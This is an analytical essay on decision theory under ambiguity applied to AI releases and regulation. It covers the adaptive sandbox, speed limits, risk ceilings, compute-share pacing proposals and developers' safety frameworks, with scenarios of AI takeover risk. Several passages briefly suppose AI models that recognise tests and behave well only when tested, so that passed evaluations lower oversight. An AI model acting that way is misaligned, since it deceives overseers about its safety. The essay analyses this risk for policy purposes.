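A player who does foresee the switch would rather not hear the news. With a $100 prize, the lowest expected payoff is about $67 for bet IV and about $33 for bet III. Hearing the news amounts to swapping bet IV for bet III, so the player would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing it. This is odd because the theory starts from people's dislike of missing information.

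The player could instead stick to the original plan by force of will, but the choice then depends on money already spent. Suppose the player can pay in advance to have yellow win as well. Someone who paid planned to bet on black, and someone who didn't planned to bet on red. Once both know that the ball isn't yellow, they face the same choice between red and black, but sticking to their plans makes them choose differently.

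The economists Hanany and Klibanoff proposed discarding the probability models that would make sticking to the plan look unreasonable. In the urn, that means ignoring every composition with fewer than 15 black balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Their objection is particularly strong for AI releases, where a developer following this method could drop the pessimists' model because it conflicts with the launch schedule.

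A defender might say that people often limit their own later choices, as when a smoker throws away cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a craving is a fact about the body, while a decision-maker makes up a set of probability models and can revise it. That seems right for one person thinking clearly but less convincing for a company, where different people may make the later decision under commercial pressure. Fixing the plan in advance is then sensible for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Even so, no regulator should accept a rule that gives a developer a reason to avoid running a safety test.

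The critique covers rules that are consistent with Ellsberg's choices and rank every option. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly leave out minimax regret.

### Sets that keep plans consistent

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2001; journal version 2003) work out when a maxmin decision-maker never has to abandon a plan. They call preferences dynamically consistent if, whenever two plans are the same up to now and one will look at least as good as the other tomorrow whatever the news, that plan also looks at least as good today. They prove that maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the decision-maker updates every model in the set by Bayes' rule and the set is "rectangular".

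A set is rectangular if people can mix and match its parts. Take the probabilities of the next piece of news from one model, m. Take what happens after a clean pilot from a second model, q, and what happens after a flaw from a third, r. The combined model gives outcome x the probability

m(clean) × q(x | clean) + m(flaw) × r(x | flaw)

A rectangular set contains every such combination at every step. The decision-maker can then work backwards from the last decision, using the worst case at each step, and get the same answer as by taking a single worst case over the whole plan.

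The set with just the optimists' and pessimists' views of the pilot isn't rectangular. To make it rectangular, the developer has to add a view that combines the optimists' 90 per cent chance of a clean pilot with the pessimists' estimate of the danger afterwards. Under this view, the plan to release is worth −175. The lowest value of holding is still 5, so the developer plans from the start to hold after a clean pilot, and it follows that plan.

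Consistency here lowers the developer's best guarantee from 25 units to 5, and a clean pilot can no longer lead to a release. The developer also has to take seriously a view that neither group of experts holds. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe this step as adding experts to the panel until the set is rectangular. In the pilot example, the added expert fears a dangerous AI model that usually passes its pilot, which is reasonable if AI models can recognize tests. In other cases the added views are absurd. Making the set for Ellsberg's urn rectangular lets the probability of red range from one in nine to certainty, although everybody knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. It also reverses the preference for bet IV over bet III, a preference that the theory of ambiguity was developed to explain.

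Epstein and Schneider concede that consistency is problematic in the urn example. They defend it for settings where people naturally think one step ahead, and they distinguish the models a person considers possible from the larger set that person uses to decide. Their position is coherent, but it makes the advice to inspect worst-case probabilities harder to follow, because an absurd worst case might come from enlarging the set and not from any expert.

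Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which news arrives. A set that is rectangular when the pilot comes before an outside audit may not be if the audit comes first. A single limit on relative entropy over the whole future, as in the constraint form of robust control, does not produce a rectangular set. If distorting the probabilities for the pilot uses up the limit, none is left for the release, so the set excludes the combination of both distortions. Epstein and Schneider suggest setting a separate limit at each step instead. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth ambiguity model needs a similar condition.

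Rectangular sets can grow as evidence arrives. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a forecaster's range widens after a large forecast error and narrows again only gradually. A developer could reasonably do the same when an AI model does something that no evaluation had predicted.

Malladi points out that a weak form of consistency holds automatically if the worst case is taken over possible facts instead of probability models. New information then only rules out possible facts, so today's worst case is the worst of tomorrow's possible worst cases. This helps a firm searching for the right price without knowing its demand curve. It is less useful for catastrophes because it requires the cruder maximin rule, which ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

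For the developer in the pilot example, the simplest remedy is probably to publish in advance what it will do after each result, and to make that plan hard to abandon. This keeps the guarantee of 25 units without adding any models, but after a clean pilot the developer has to act in a way that its own rule would reject if applied afresh.

### What an irreversible step gives up

The order of decisions matters even to a developer who averages over competing estimates. Suppose the optimists put p at 0.0001, the pessimists put it at 0.02, and the developer gives the pessimists a weight of 3 per cent. If the developer decides only once, full release is worth about 65 units and staged release about 57. Now suppose the period of use has two halves, each with half the benefit and half the risk, and the developer learns after the first half which group is right.

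| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Full release that nobody can undo | 65 |
| Staged release throughout | 57 |
| Staged release, then full release or holding, depending on the evidence | 74 |
| Full release that the developer can withdraw if the pessimists are right | 79 |

An open-weight release belongs in the first row because it cannot be withdrawn. Being able to withdraw the model is worth about 14 units, the difference between the first and last rows. Economists call this option value, the benefit of being able to act on evidence that arrives later, and an irreversible step gives it up. In this example, staging is the best choice for an irreversible release, even though full release is best in the one-off comparison.

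Option value depends on learning, so if the developer learned nothing in the first half, an irreversible full release would again be the best choice. Option value also doesn't change the maxmin choice. If p is 0.02, half a period of staged release still loses 20 units, so the lowest value of staging improves from −40 to −20, which is still below that of holding. Because holding may reveal little about how the AI model behaves in use, a maxmin developer might never get the evidence that would change its mind, and could hold indefinitely.

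### A limit on a firm that knows more than its regulator

Another problem for a regulator is that most of the learning happens inside the firm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to this problem, with AI as one of its main examples.

In the model, a firm chooses the level l to which it develops a technology, where l could stand for research, computing power or the extent of deployment. No one can reverse that choice. The technology is either beneficial, so a higher l is better, or harmful, so a higher l is worse. The regulator and the firm start out assigning the same probability to its being beneficial. Both learn as l rises, but the firm learns at least as much as the regulator and perhaps much more.

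The firm is also less cautious. Its payoff is g(v), where v is society's payoff and g is increasing and convex (it gets steeper as v rises). This could be because the firm bears only part of the harm, captures an outsized share of the gains or is racing rivals.

The regulator sets a tax for each level, which can be infinite (a ban) and can depend on what the regulator has learned. It wants the tax schedule with the highest value of

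min over the firm's learning and preferences of E[ v(level at which the firm stops) ]

The best guarantee comes from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive sandbox. The regulator uses only its own information to work out where it would stop if it ran the project itself. The firm can go up to that level without charge, but no further. The limit rises or falls as the regulator's own evidence changes.

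The first step of the proof is that no tax schedule can guarantee the regulator more than it would get by running the project itself, because the firm may know nothing more than the regulator. The second step is that the sandbox always does at least that well. If the firm goes all the way to the limit, the result is exactly what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops earlier, it must have learned something discouraging. The regulator would also want to stop if it had seen the same evidence, because it is more cautious than the firm and no tax has distorted the firm's decision. The firm's private knowledge therefore never makes the regulator worse off.

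Other schedules offer the same guarantee. They all set the same limit as the sandbox, and they never make a firm below it worse off for continuing up to it. Except for schedules that alternate between penalties and rewards, they therefore subsidize progress towards the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the sandbox does at least as well as any of these whatever the firm learns or wants, and sometimes better, because a subsidy can keep a firm going after bad news. They connect this with complaints that financial regulators became promoters of the firms in their sandboxes.

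The sandbox also avoids the reversals that occur under maxmin. When a firm stops early, the regulator can infer that it should want to stop too, so it has no reason to loosen the rules. When a firm reaches the limit and asks for more room, the regulator can't rule out that the firm's evidence is only mildly encouraging, so it has a reason to keep the limit. Among the schedules with the best guarantee, the sandbox is the only one that the regulator never has a clear reason to change, provided there are finitely many levels. This test is fairly weak, since it requires only that no other schedule would be at least as good in every case and better in some.

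### Weak optimism

Koh and Sanguanmoo also describe the worst case without a hard limit, in which the firm receives either conclusive news that the technology is harmful or no news at all. Each step without bad news makes the firm slightly more confident, just enough for it to continue but not enough for the regulator to agree. They call this weak optimism. This pattern is plausible for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because the absence of a disaster is some evidence of safety, but not much.

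An invented example shows how a tax can fail. Suppose a technology at level l is worth l if beneficial and −l² if harmful, the probability that it is beneficial is 90 per cent, and the firm bears a quarter of any harm. With no further evidence, the regulator would stop at a level of 4.5 and the firm at 18. A tax of 0.675 per unit makes the firm stop at 4.5 too, so it seems to correct the problem.

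Now suppose the firm starts to learn at that point, in the way just described. To continue at level 10, it needs to be about 94.6 per cent confident that the technology is beneficial, while the regulator would want 95.2 per cent. The gap is small, but the firm keeps passing points where the regulator would have stopped. If the maximum level is 100, a harmful technology reaches it about 6 per cent of the time, and society's average payoff is about −19, compared with a guaranteed payoff of about 2 under a hard limit at 4.5.

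If the harm at large scales outgrows the benefit without bound, and the regulator knows neither what the firm will learn nor what it wants, then the worst-case loss under any schedule without a hard limit grows without bound as the possible scale increases. Small differences in caution (γ) can matter a lot. In one example with a tax proportional to scale, the kind of utility function that Jones uses, and a regulator's γ of 2, the worst payoff levels off at about −3 if the firm's γ is 1.6 but has no lower bound if it is 1.4.

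The hard limit gives up a lot when the firm is well informed. If the firm in the example knew the truth from the start, it would go to level 100 with a beneficial technology and drop a harmful one, for an average payoff of 90. The limit of 4.5 would give up nearly all of that. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that robustness can't reduce the payoff much, because a regulator that learns quickly will soon move the limit, and a regulator that learns slowly needs protection from weak optimism. Their argument for the slow case is incomplete. They show that a regulator with sufficiently spread-out beliefs about the firm would also impose some hard limit, but that limit could be much higher. The result is probably a better argument for improving the regulator's own ability to test AI models than for any particular limit.

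### Speed limits

The sandbox model does not include time, and the firm learns only by going further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a while, so scale and time can both matter. Scaling up risks spreading something harmful that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits.

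The firm now chooses a level in each period, which can't be lower than the previous period's level. Society receives v in every period, with later periods discounted. The regulator again works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology. That path sets a ceiling for each period, which depends on what the regulator has learned by then. The firm pays nothing below the ceiling and may not exceed it.

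In the 90 per cent example, suppose there are two periods and both sides will know the truth by the second. If the technology proves beneficial, the ceiling rises to the maximum. If it proves harmful, society is stuck with the level it reached in the first period. With little discounting, the first-period ceiling falls from 4.5 to about 2.3, because going slowly at first limits the damage later.

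Two theorems carry over from the sandbox. The adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee over everything the firm might learn or want (Theorem 1). If there are finitely many technology levels, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator never has a clear reason to abandon (Theorem 2).

The upper limit on the guarantee comes from the same argument as before, but the rest of Theorem 1 is harder to prove. A firm may now stay below the ceiling to keep its options open, even though going further would pay off today. The regulator needs to know that it benefits from this too. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the last period and show that, at any point,

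regulator's gain from a lower level ≥ k × firm's gain from a lower level

where k is a positive number that depends on the firm's preferences. So whenever a firm gains by holding back, the regulator gains as well. For Theorem 2, they show that any rival policy with the same guarantee must at some point reward the firm for going further. Removing the reward makes firms stop sooner when they have doubts, which is better for the regulator, so the regulator would want to change the policy partway through.

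The name "speed limit" is slightly imprecise, because the policy caps the level at each date rather than how fast it rises. A firm that has held back may therefore jump straight to the cap. A regulator worried about sudden jumps would need an additional rule.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for safety work that can turn a harmful technology into a beneficial one while society waits. The same kind of limit remains best if the regulator knows how fast this happens. When the regulator doesn't know, hazard caps and deadlines become relevant.

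### What these guarantees leave out

The rules in both papers are robust to uncertainty about the firm, but not about the technology. Both papers assume that the regulator and the firm share a single probability that the technology is harmful, and that the regulator knows how large the harm would be at every level. Experts on AI dispute both quantities. In the invented example, the one-period limit is 0.5 if the probability that the technology is beneficial is 50 per cent, 4.5 if it is 90 per cent and 49.5 if it is 99 per cent. A regulator could put the most pessimistic credible probability into the formula, but neither paper proves that this gives the best guarantee, and using a range of probabilities could bring back the inconsistency of the pilot example.

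The theorems also assume that the firm is never more cautious than society. A firm that fears lawsuits or bad publicity might stop when society would want it to continue, so the regulator could no longer assume that an early stop is good news. The theorems assume there is only one firm, so the regulator doesn't have to worry about a rival abroad that ignores the limit. The regulator must also be able to measure the level, which is difficult if a developer can make an AI model more capable without more training.

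The results concern the form of regulation and don't determine how strict it should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. They may be right, but an absence of harm is also the kind of evidence that sustains weak optimism.

Staged release by AI companies resembles these policies, except that each company sets its own limits, using its own information and its own view of the harm. The argument about a less cautious firm therefore applies to the limits themselves.

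### Making caution fall as uncertainty falls

The sandbox adjusts a limit as the regulator learns, whereas Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, adjust the size of the ambiguity set. Their method is for agents that make a sequence of decisions in an unfamiliar environment, such as a self-driving car facing a driver of unclear intent or a language model using software tools. It isn't a method for regulators or one-off releases.

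The agent has a list of possible environments and a probability b(z) for each. It measures its uncertainty by entropy:

H(b) = −Σ_z b(z) × log b(z)

The entropy H(b) is zero when the agent is certain which environment it is in and highest when all the environments are equally likely. At each step, the agent averages over the environments to get a reference model of what happens next, and prepares for the worst model within a distance of β × H(b) from it, where β is a fixed number. As the agent learns, the set of models it guards against shrinks and its behaviour approaches ordinary expected-value maximization. A surprise that makes the agent less certain widens the set again.

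The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. With this distance, unlike with relative entropy, the imagined opponent can put probability on a catastrophe that has zero probability under the reference model.

Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the value of this approach always lies between the value of staying maximally cautious and the average value of acting with full knowledge. The gap to full knowledge closes if the agent keeps encountering evidence that distinguishes the environments. They haven't tested the method at scale.

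Their worked example doesn't show that the method improves decisions. An agent crossing a bridge can sprint, which is quick but ends in a fall if conditions are hostile, or crawl, which is slow but safe. The agent switches to sprinting when it is 98.3 per cent confident that conditions are benign. An agent that maximized expected value would switch at the same point, because the method's extra caution lowers the value of both actions equally.

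Tying caution to entropy also has drawbacks for catastrophic risks. Entropy ignores the stakes, so being unsure between two harmless environments widens the set as much as being unsure whether a catastrophe is coming. Entropy also measures uncertainty only among the environments on the list. If an AI model behaves well whenever someone tests it, each test it passes makes its overseer more certain, so the set shrinks and caution falls even though the model is no safer. A minimum size for the set would limit this problem, but the overseer would then stay somewhat cautious even about a model that really is safe.

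## Guaranteeing a risk ceiling when the value of safety research is unknown

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits protect a regulator who knows less than the firm. Several 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which neither the regulator nor the firm knows. If it reduces the danger a lot, a short delay makes AI much safer, but if it reduces it very little, meeting a strict limit on danger could take years.

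### Proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested how the United States could start by itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options:

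- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power (compute) to serve customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish
- a rule that AI research may use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months
- a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1 per cent a month

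They think the cap would be the best option if the government could run it competently. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates.

The 1 per cent figure comes from a worked example, not a measurement. In the example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which the cap reduces to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China. Spread over 18 months and three companies, a 40 per cent risk is a little under 1 per cent per company per month. If the cap stretched the period to 30 months, the average would be closer to 0.6 per cent. Lifland and colleagues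 admit that even 1 per cent is enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US aviation rules allow.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers can learn far more from today's models. An extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could therefore greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time for alignment research (work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend).

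Amodei's plan to slow AI development without halting it starts with independent evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how quickly safety research works.

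### Hazard, knowledge and productivity

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), analyses what a regulator can promise without settling that disagreement. The regulator wants to promise a ceiling on the hazard of catastrophe at every moment, and a deadline that ensures no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months come from Lifland and colleagues' estimate of how long China would take to catch up if the United States halted.

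In Gan's model, a lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and the total doubles every six months. Capability F rises from 0 (AI that automates coding) to 1 (AI that outperforms top experts). The monthly hazard is

[ h(F) + k(F) × pace ] × e^(−S)

The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of operating a model of capability F. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both hazards for every later model.

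If the lab gains no safety knowledge, slowing down steadily increases the risk. The lab still has to cover the same range of capability, so the total step hazard doesn't change, but it spends longer operating a dangerous model at each level. The extra time helps only if the lab learns enough from it to offset this added risk.

Safety knowledge grows each month by

a × σ × y

where σ is the fitted amount of learning at the lab's usual level of effort, y is a multiplier for changing that effort, and a is the unknown productivity of safety research. Gan sets a at 1 for the productivity that fits Lifland and colleagues' example, treating their cap as a 12-month pause at the start that cuts the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. At that value, a month of research with 5 per cent of the lab's compute removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Using all the compute speeds up learning only about 2.7 times,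 because of diminishing returns.

The regulator has to commit to a rule before learning a, the productivity of safety research, so a promise is a guarantee only if it holds for every value of a that the regulator can't rule out. This range of values is the ambiguity set, and only its lower end matters, as with maxmin expected utility when every option has the same worst model. But maxmin always ranks the options, whereas Gan tests whether any option keeps both promises, and there may be none that does.

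### The minimum learning time

Just before the end of the period, the lab is operating a model with a capability of almost 1. Even if development has slowed to a crawl, the hazard is at least h(1) × e^(−S). To keep this below a ceiling c, the lab needs

S ≥ log[ h(1) / c ]

In Gan's scenario, h(1) is 2.82 a month, so without safety knowledge a catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. Gan chose this ceiling so that, when a is 1, a lab slowing just enough to obey it would use exactly the 12 months allowed.

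The final hazard is thus about 57 times the ceiling. The lab needs about 4.05 units of knowledge, which is 5.8 halvings. Even with all its compute in safety research, it can gain at most 0.236 × a units a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months when a is 1. The whole period must therefore last at least

4.05 / (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2 / a months

The regulator has 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. Learning takes 17.2 months if research productivity, a, is 1, but 34.4 months if a is 0.5. It fits within the 30 months only if a is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57. If a might be lower than that, no rule can guarantee both promises, because rearranging the schedule doesn't speed up learning.

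This means the regulator would have to be sure that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes at least 4.8 per cent of later hazard. If *a* could be arbitrarily close to zero, the regulator couldn't guarantee any ceiling below 2.82 by any deadline.

### Learning first and then developing

A lab can pass this test by spending all its compute on safety, but then it never develops a stronger model. Gan finds a policy, called learn-then-replay, that passes the test and still lets the lab develop one. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and its capability stays at 0. It then follows the original full-speed path exactly a year late.

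This works because compute quadruples during the year of learning. The lab originally needed half its compute for capability research, but now it can follow the same path with an eighth and put the rest into safety research. If *a* is about 0.69, the lab gains 1.96 units of knowledge in the first year and 2.78 in the next 18 months. The total of 4.74 is just enough to keep the hazard under the ceiling at the end.

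The policy needs 4.74 units instead of 4.05 because the lab is still advancing at full pace when it reaches the last milestone. Step hazard then equals state hazard, so the lab needs one more halving. Learn-then-replay meets both guarantees whenever a is at least 0.69. For a between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan hasn't found a policy that meets both or shown that none exists.

When the productivity of safety research (a) is 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. This slightly understates the improvement, because the 75 per cent figure assumes that a is 1, and full speed would be more dangerous if safety research were less productive. When a is 0.5, the full-speed risk is 93.5 per cent.

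Under the policy, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years and get no services for the first 30 months. The percentage is low because compute grows so quickly that the full-speed value over five years is nearly 14 times the value over the first two. Lengthening the full-speed period from 18 to 36 months lowers the minimum productivity for learn-then-replay to 0.59, but raises the five-year loss to 43 per cent because customers wait four years for services.

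Better evidence about safety research would let the lab keep the promises with a much smaller loss. If the regulator could rule out any a below 1, the lab could learn for only seven and a half months and then give customers 39 per cent of its compute, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1 per cent. Both this policy and the more cautious one obey the same ceiling, but if a is 1, this policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2 per cent under the more cautious one.

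Learning first is also less attractive if early knowledge becomes outdated. If half of it is lost as capability rises from 0 to 1, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of about 1.07. If research also becomes three times as productive over that range, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to about month nine, leaving a 27 per cent risk instead of 30. Amodei argues that researchers learn far more from current models than from older ones. This suggests that productivity rises with capability, but it doesn't show how much of today's knowledge will still apply to the next models.

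### Fixing compute shares instead

A regulator can instead fix how a lab divides its compute. The lab's schedule then doesn't depend on a, so the regulator can guarantee the deadline but not the level of risk. A risk ceiling guarantees a limit on risk but lets the delay vary. Gan compares the two using minimum shares that leave 7.7 per cent of compute for capability research and put 25 per cent into safety. Under the ceiling, the lab develops at full speed until it reaches the limit, then slows just enough to stay within it and moves the freed compute into safety research.

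| Productivity of safety research (a) | Delay, fixed shares | Risk, fixed shares | Delay, ceiling | Risk, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

For each row, Gan adjusted the underlying hazards so that full speed carries a 75 per cent risk. In the last two rows, the ceiling therefore makes a catastrophe more likely than full speed does. The lab never exceeds the monthly limit, but it stays near the limit for so long that the danger adds up. If the hazards stay fixed instead, the ceiling reduces the risk from 93.5 to 88 per cent when a is 0.5, but it delays development by 33 months.

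A monthly ceiling is thus a weak guarantee of overall safety. A lab could obey the scenario's ceiling for 30 months and still have a 77 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. Learn-then-replay does much better under the same ceiling because it starts learning long before the limit forces it to. A cap on the total hazard over the whole period would limit the risk more directly, but it would have the same problem with the deadline.

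Fixed shares can also raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, the risk rises from 75 to about 80 per cent because the lab spends longer operating each dangerous model. But fixed shares are more dependable than a ceiling when some learning is possible. Across ten versions of the safety technology, each with a year's delay, fixed shares cut the risk by between 15 and 71 percentage points, while the effect of a ceiling ranges from a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74.

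Lifland and colleagues nevertheless argue that a good system of risk caps would beat constant shares. Constant shares add most of the extra time early, when models are less capable, whereas a cap adds it later, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment. Gan's calculations partly support them, since a risk ceiling does best when safety research becomes more productive as the lab's compute grows. But constant shares do better in the basic scenario, where research is equally productive throughout and early knowledge keeps its value. Researchers could test whether early knowledge keeps its value by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

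*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler version of fixed shares in November. Companies could use no more than 15 per cent of their compute for capability research, and independent auditors would check how they use it. Larsen and Dean estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect the delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to arrange something more lasting.

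### Judgements behind the numbers

The 75 per cent starting risk is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and many published estimates are far lower. Gan reran the scenario with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent, and the minimum productivities of 0.57 and 0.69 didn't change. But this is because Gan lowered the ceiling by the same factor as the hazard, which leaves the final hazard at 57 times the ceiling.

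A regulator might instead choose a fixed ceiling, as in the AI Futures Project's example of 1 per cent a month. Gan doesn't study a fixed ceiling at lower starting risks, but the same formulas give the results in the last column:

| Risk at full speed | Ceiling used in the rerun | Minimum productivity in the rerun (any rule / learn-then-replay) | Minimum productivity if the ceiling stays at 0.0492 |
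|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.21 |

So disagreement about the probability of catastrophe still matters even if the ceiling is fixed. Someone who puts the starting risk at 10 per cent would find that ceiling fairly easy to guarantee but much less useful.

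Nobody can observe the hazard directly, so it is hard to check whether a lab is obeying the ceiling. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 55 per cent if the hazard stays at 0.0492 a month, and still 31 per cent if it is twice as high. Assessors would therefore have to rely on arguments about why a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing argument of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Companies under pressure to continue could then get official approval for models that are still dangerous. Lifland and colleagues accept that companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and that a hostile government could misuse this subjective process.

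Productivity is just as hard to measure. The value that Gan calls 1 comes from the judgement that a year's delay would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, so 0.57 means 57 per cent of a guessed value. Experiments might show that a safety method halves some kind of bad behaviour in current models, but that wouldn't establish that it halves the chance of losing control of much stronger ones. The regulator also needs a lower limit on productivity, which takes more evidence than a plausible estimate does.

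Gan assumes that the lab follows the rule, but a company could label capability research as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish most of their safety work, so a company that mislabeled capability research would have to share the results with competitors. The two kinds of research may also overlap even if everyone is honest. If a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, the ceiling raises the risk by 24 points instead of reducing it by about 10, while fixed shares work as well as before.

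The assumption that compute keeps doubling is probably harder to defend for learn-then-replay, because a lab with no customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for new chips. Suppose its compute stayed constant during the year of learning and then grew normally. Capability research would again need half the compute, and by Gan's formulas the minimum productivity for the policy would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78.

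The model represents the rival only as a fixed 12-month deadline. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead in raw capability at four to eight months, and reach a year by assuming that a US halt would also slow China, which learns from American models and algorithms. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important advantage is compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. If so, a few months of lost research might matter less than the deadline implies. But China might speed up if it saw a chance to overtake.

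The results are quite sensitive to this deadline. If the United States could delay for only four months, no rule could guarantee the same ceiling with a productivity below 0.78, and learn-then-replay would need a productivity of about 1.03. If an agreement with China allowed a two-year delay, those figures would fall to about 0.41 and 0.48.

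## Putting a robust rule into a safety framework

Gan's ceiling limits a hazard that nobody can observe. Most developers avoid this difficulty in their safety frameworks by setting thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each developer has to decide what to do when its tests are inconclusive, and that choice implies a decision rule, though developers rarely describe their frameworks in terms of decision theory.

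### What the current frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in positions where it could do lasting sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research. Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer should be able to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, though Anthropic doesn't put a number on "strong" or "significantly".

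These arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if others don't. For its own models, it publishes a report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits justify the risks, which is roughly an expected-value comparison without numbers. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then make the final decision.

Anthropic's earlier rule was stricter. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risk below acceptable levels. From October 2024, Anthropic also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, which put the burden of proof on those who considered the model safe. It dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026 because it feared that if careful developers paused alone, the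 least careful ones would set the pace.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only threats that somebody has named and can measure. No threshold can apply to a harm that isn't on the list, so the problem of ignorance arises here too.

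OpenAI added a rule for training in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a well-organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

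A Chinese news report, Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), describes the guidelines in more detail. Someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

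The individual veto works much like maxmin, because a run goes ahead only if the most worried reviewer accepts it. Like maxmin, it can also be too cautious. If each of three reviewers independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a safe run, at least one would block it 27 per cent of the time. In practice the greater danger may be that the reviewers, who all work for the same company, overlook the same thing.

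Google DeepMind tests its models for early signs of dangerous capabilities and sets alert thresholds in advance. According to *All the labs AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, reaching a threshold triggers a response plan, which may include pausing deployment or development if the planned safeguards seem too weak. Internal governance councils review the plan, and general deployment requires an approved safety case.

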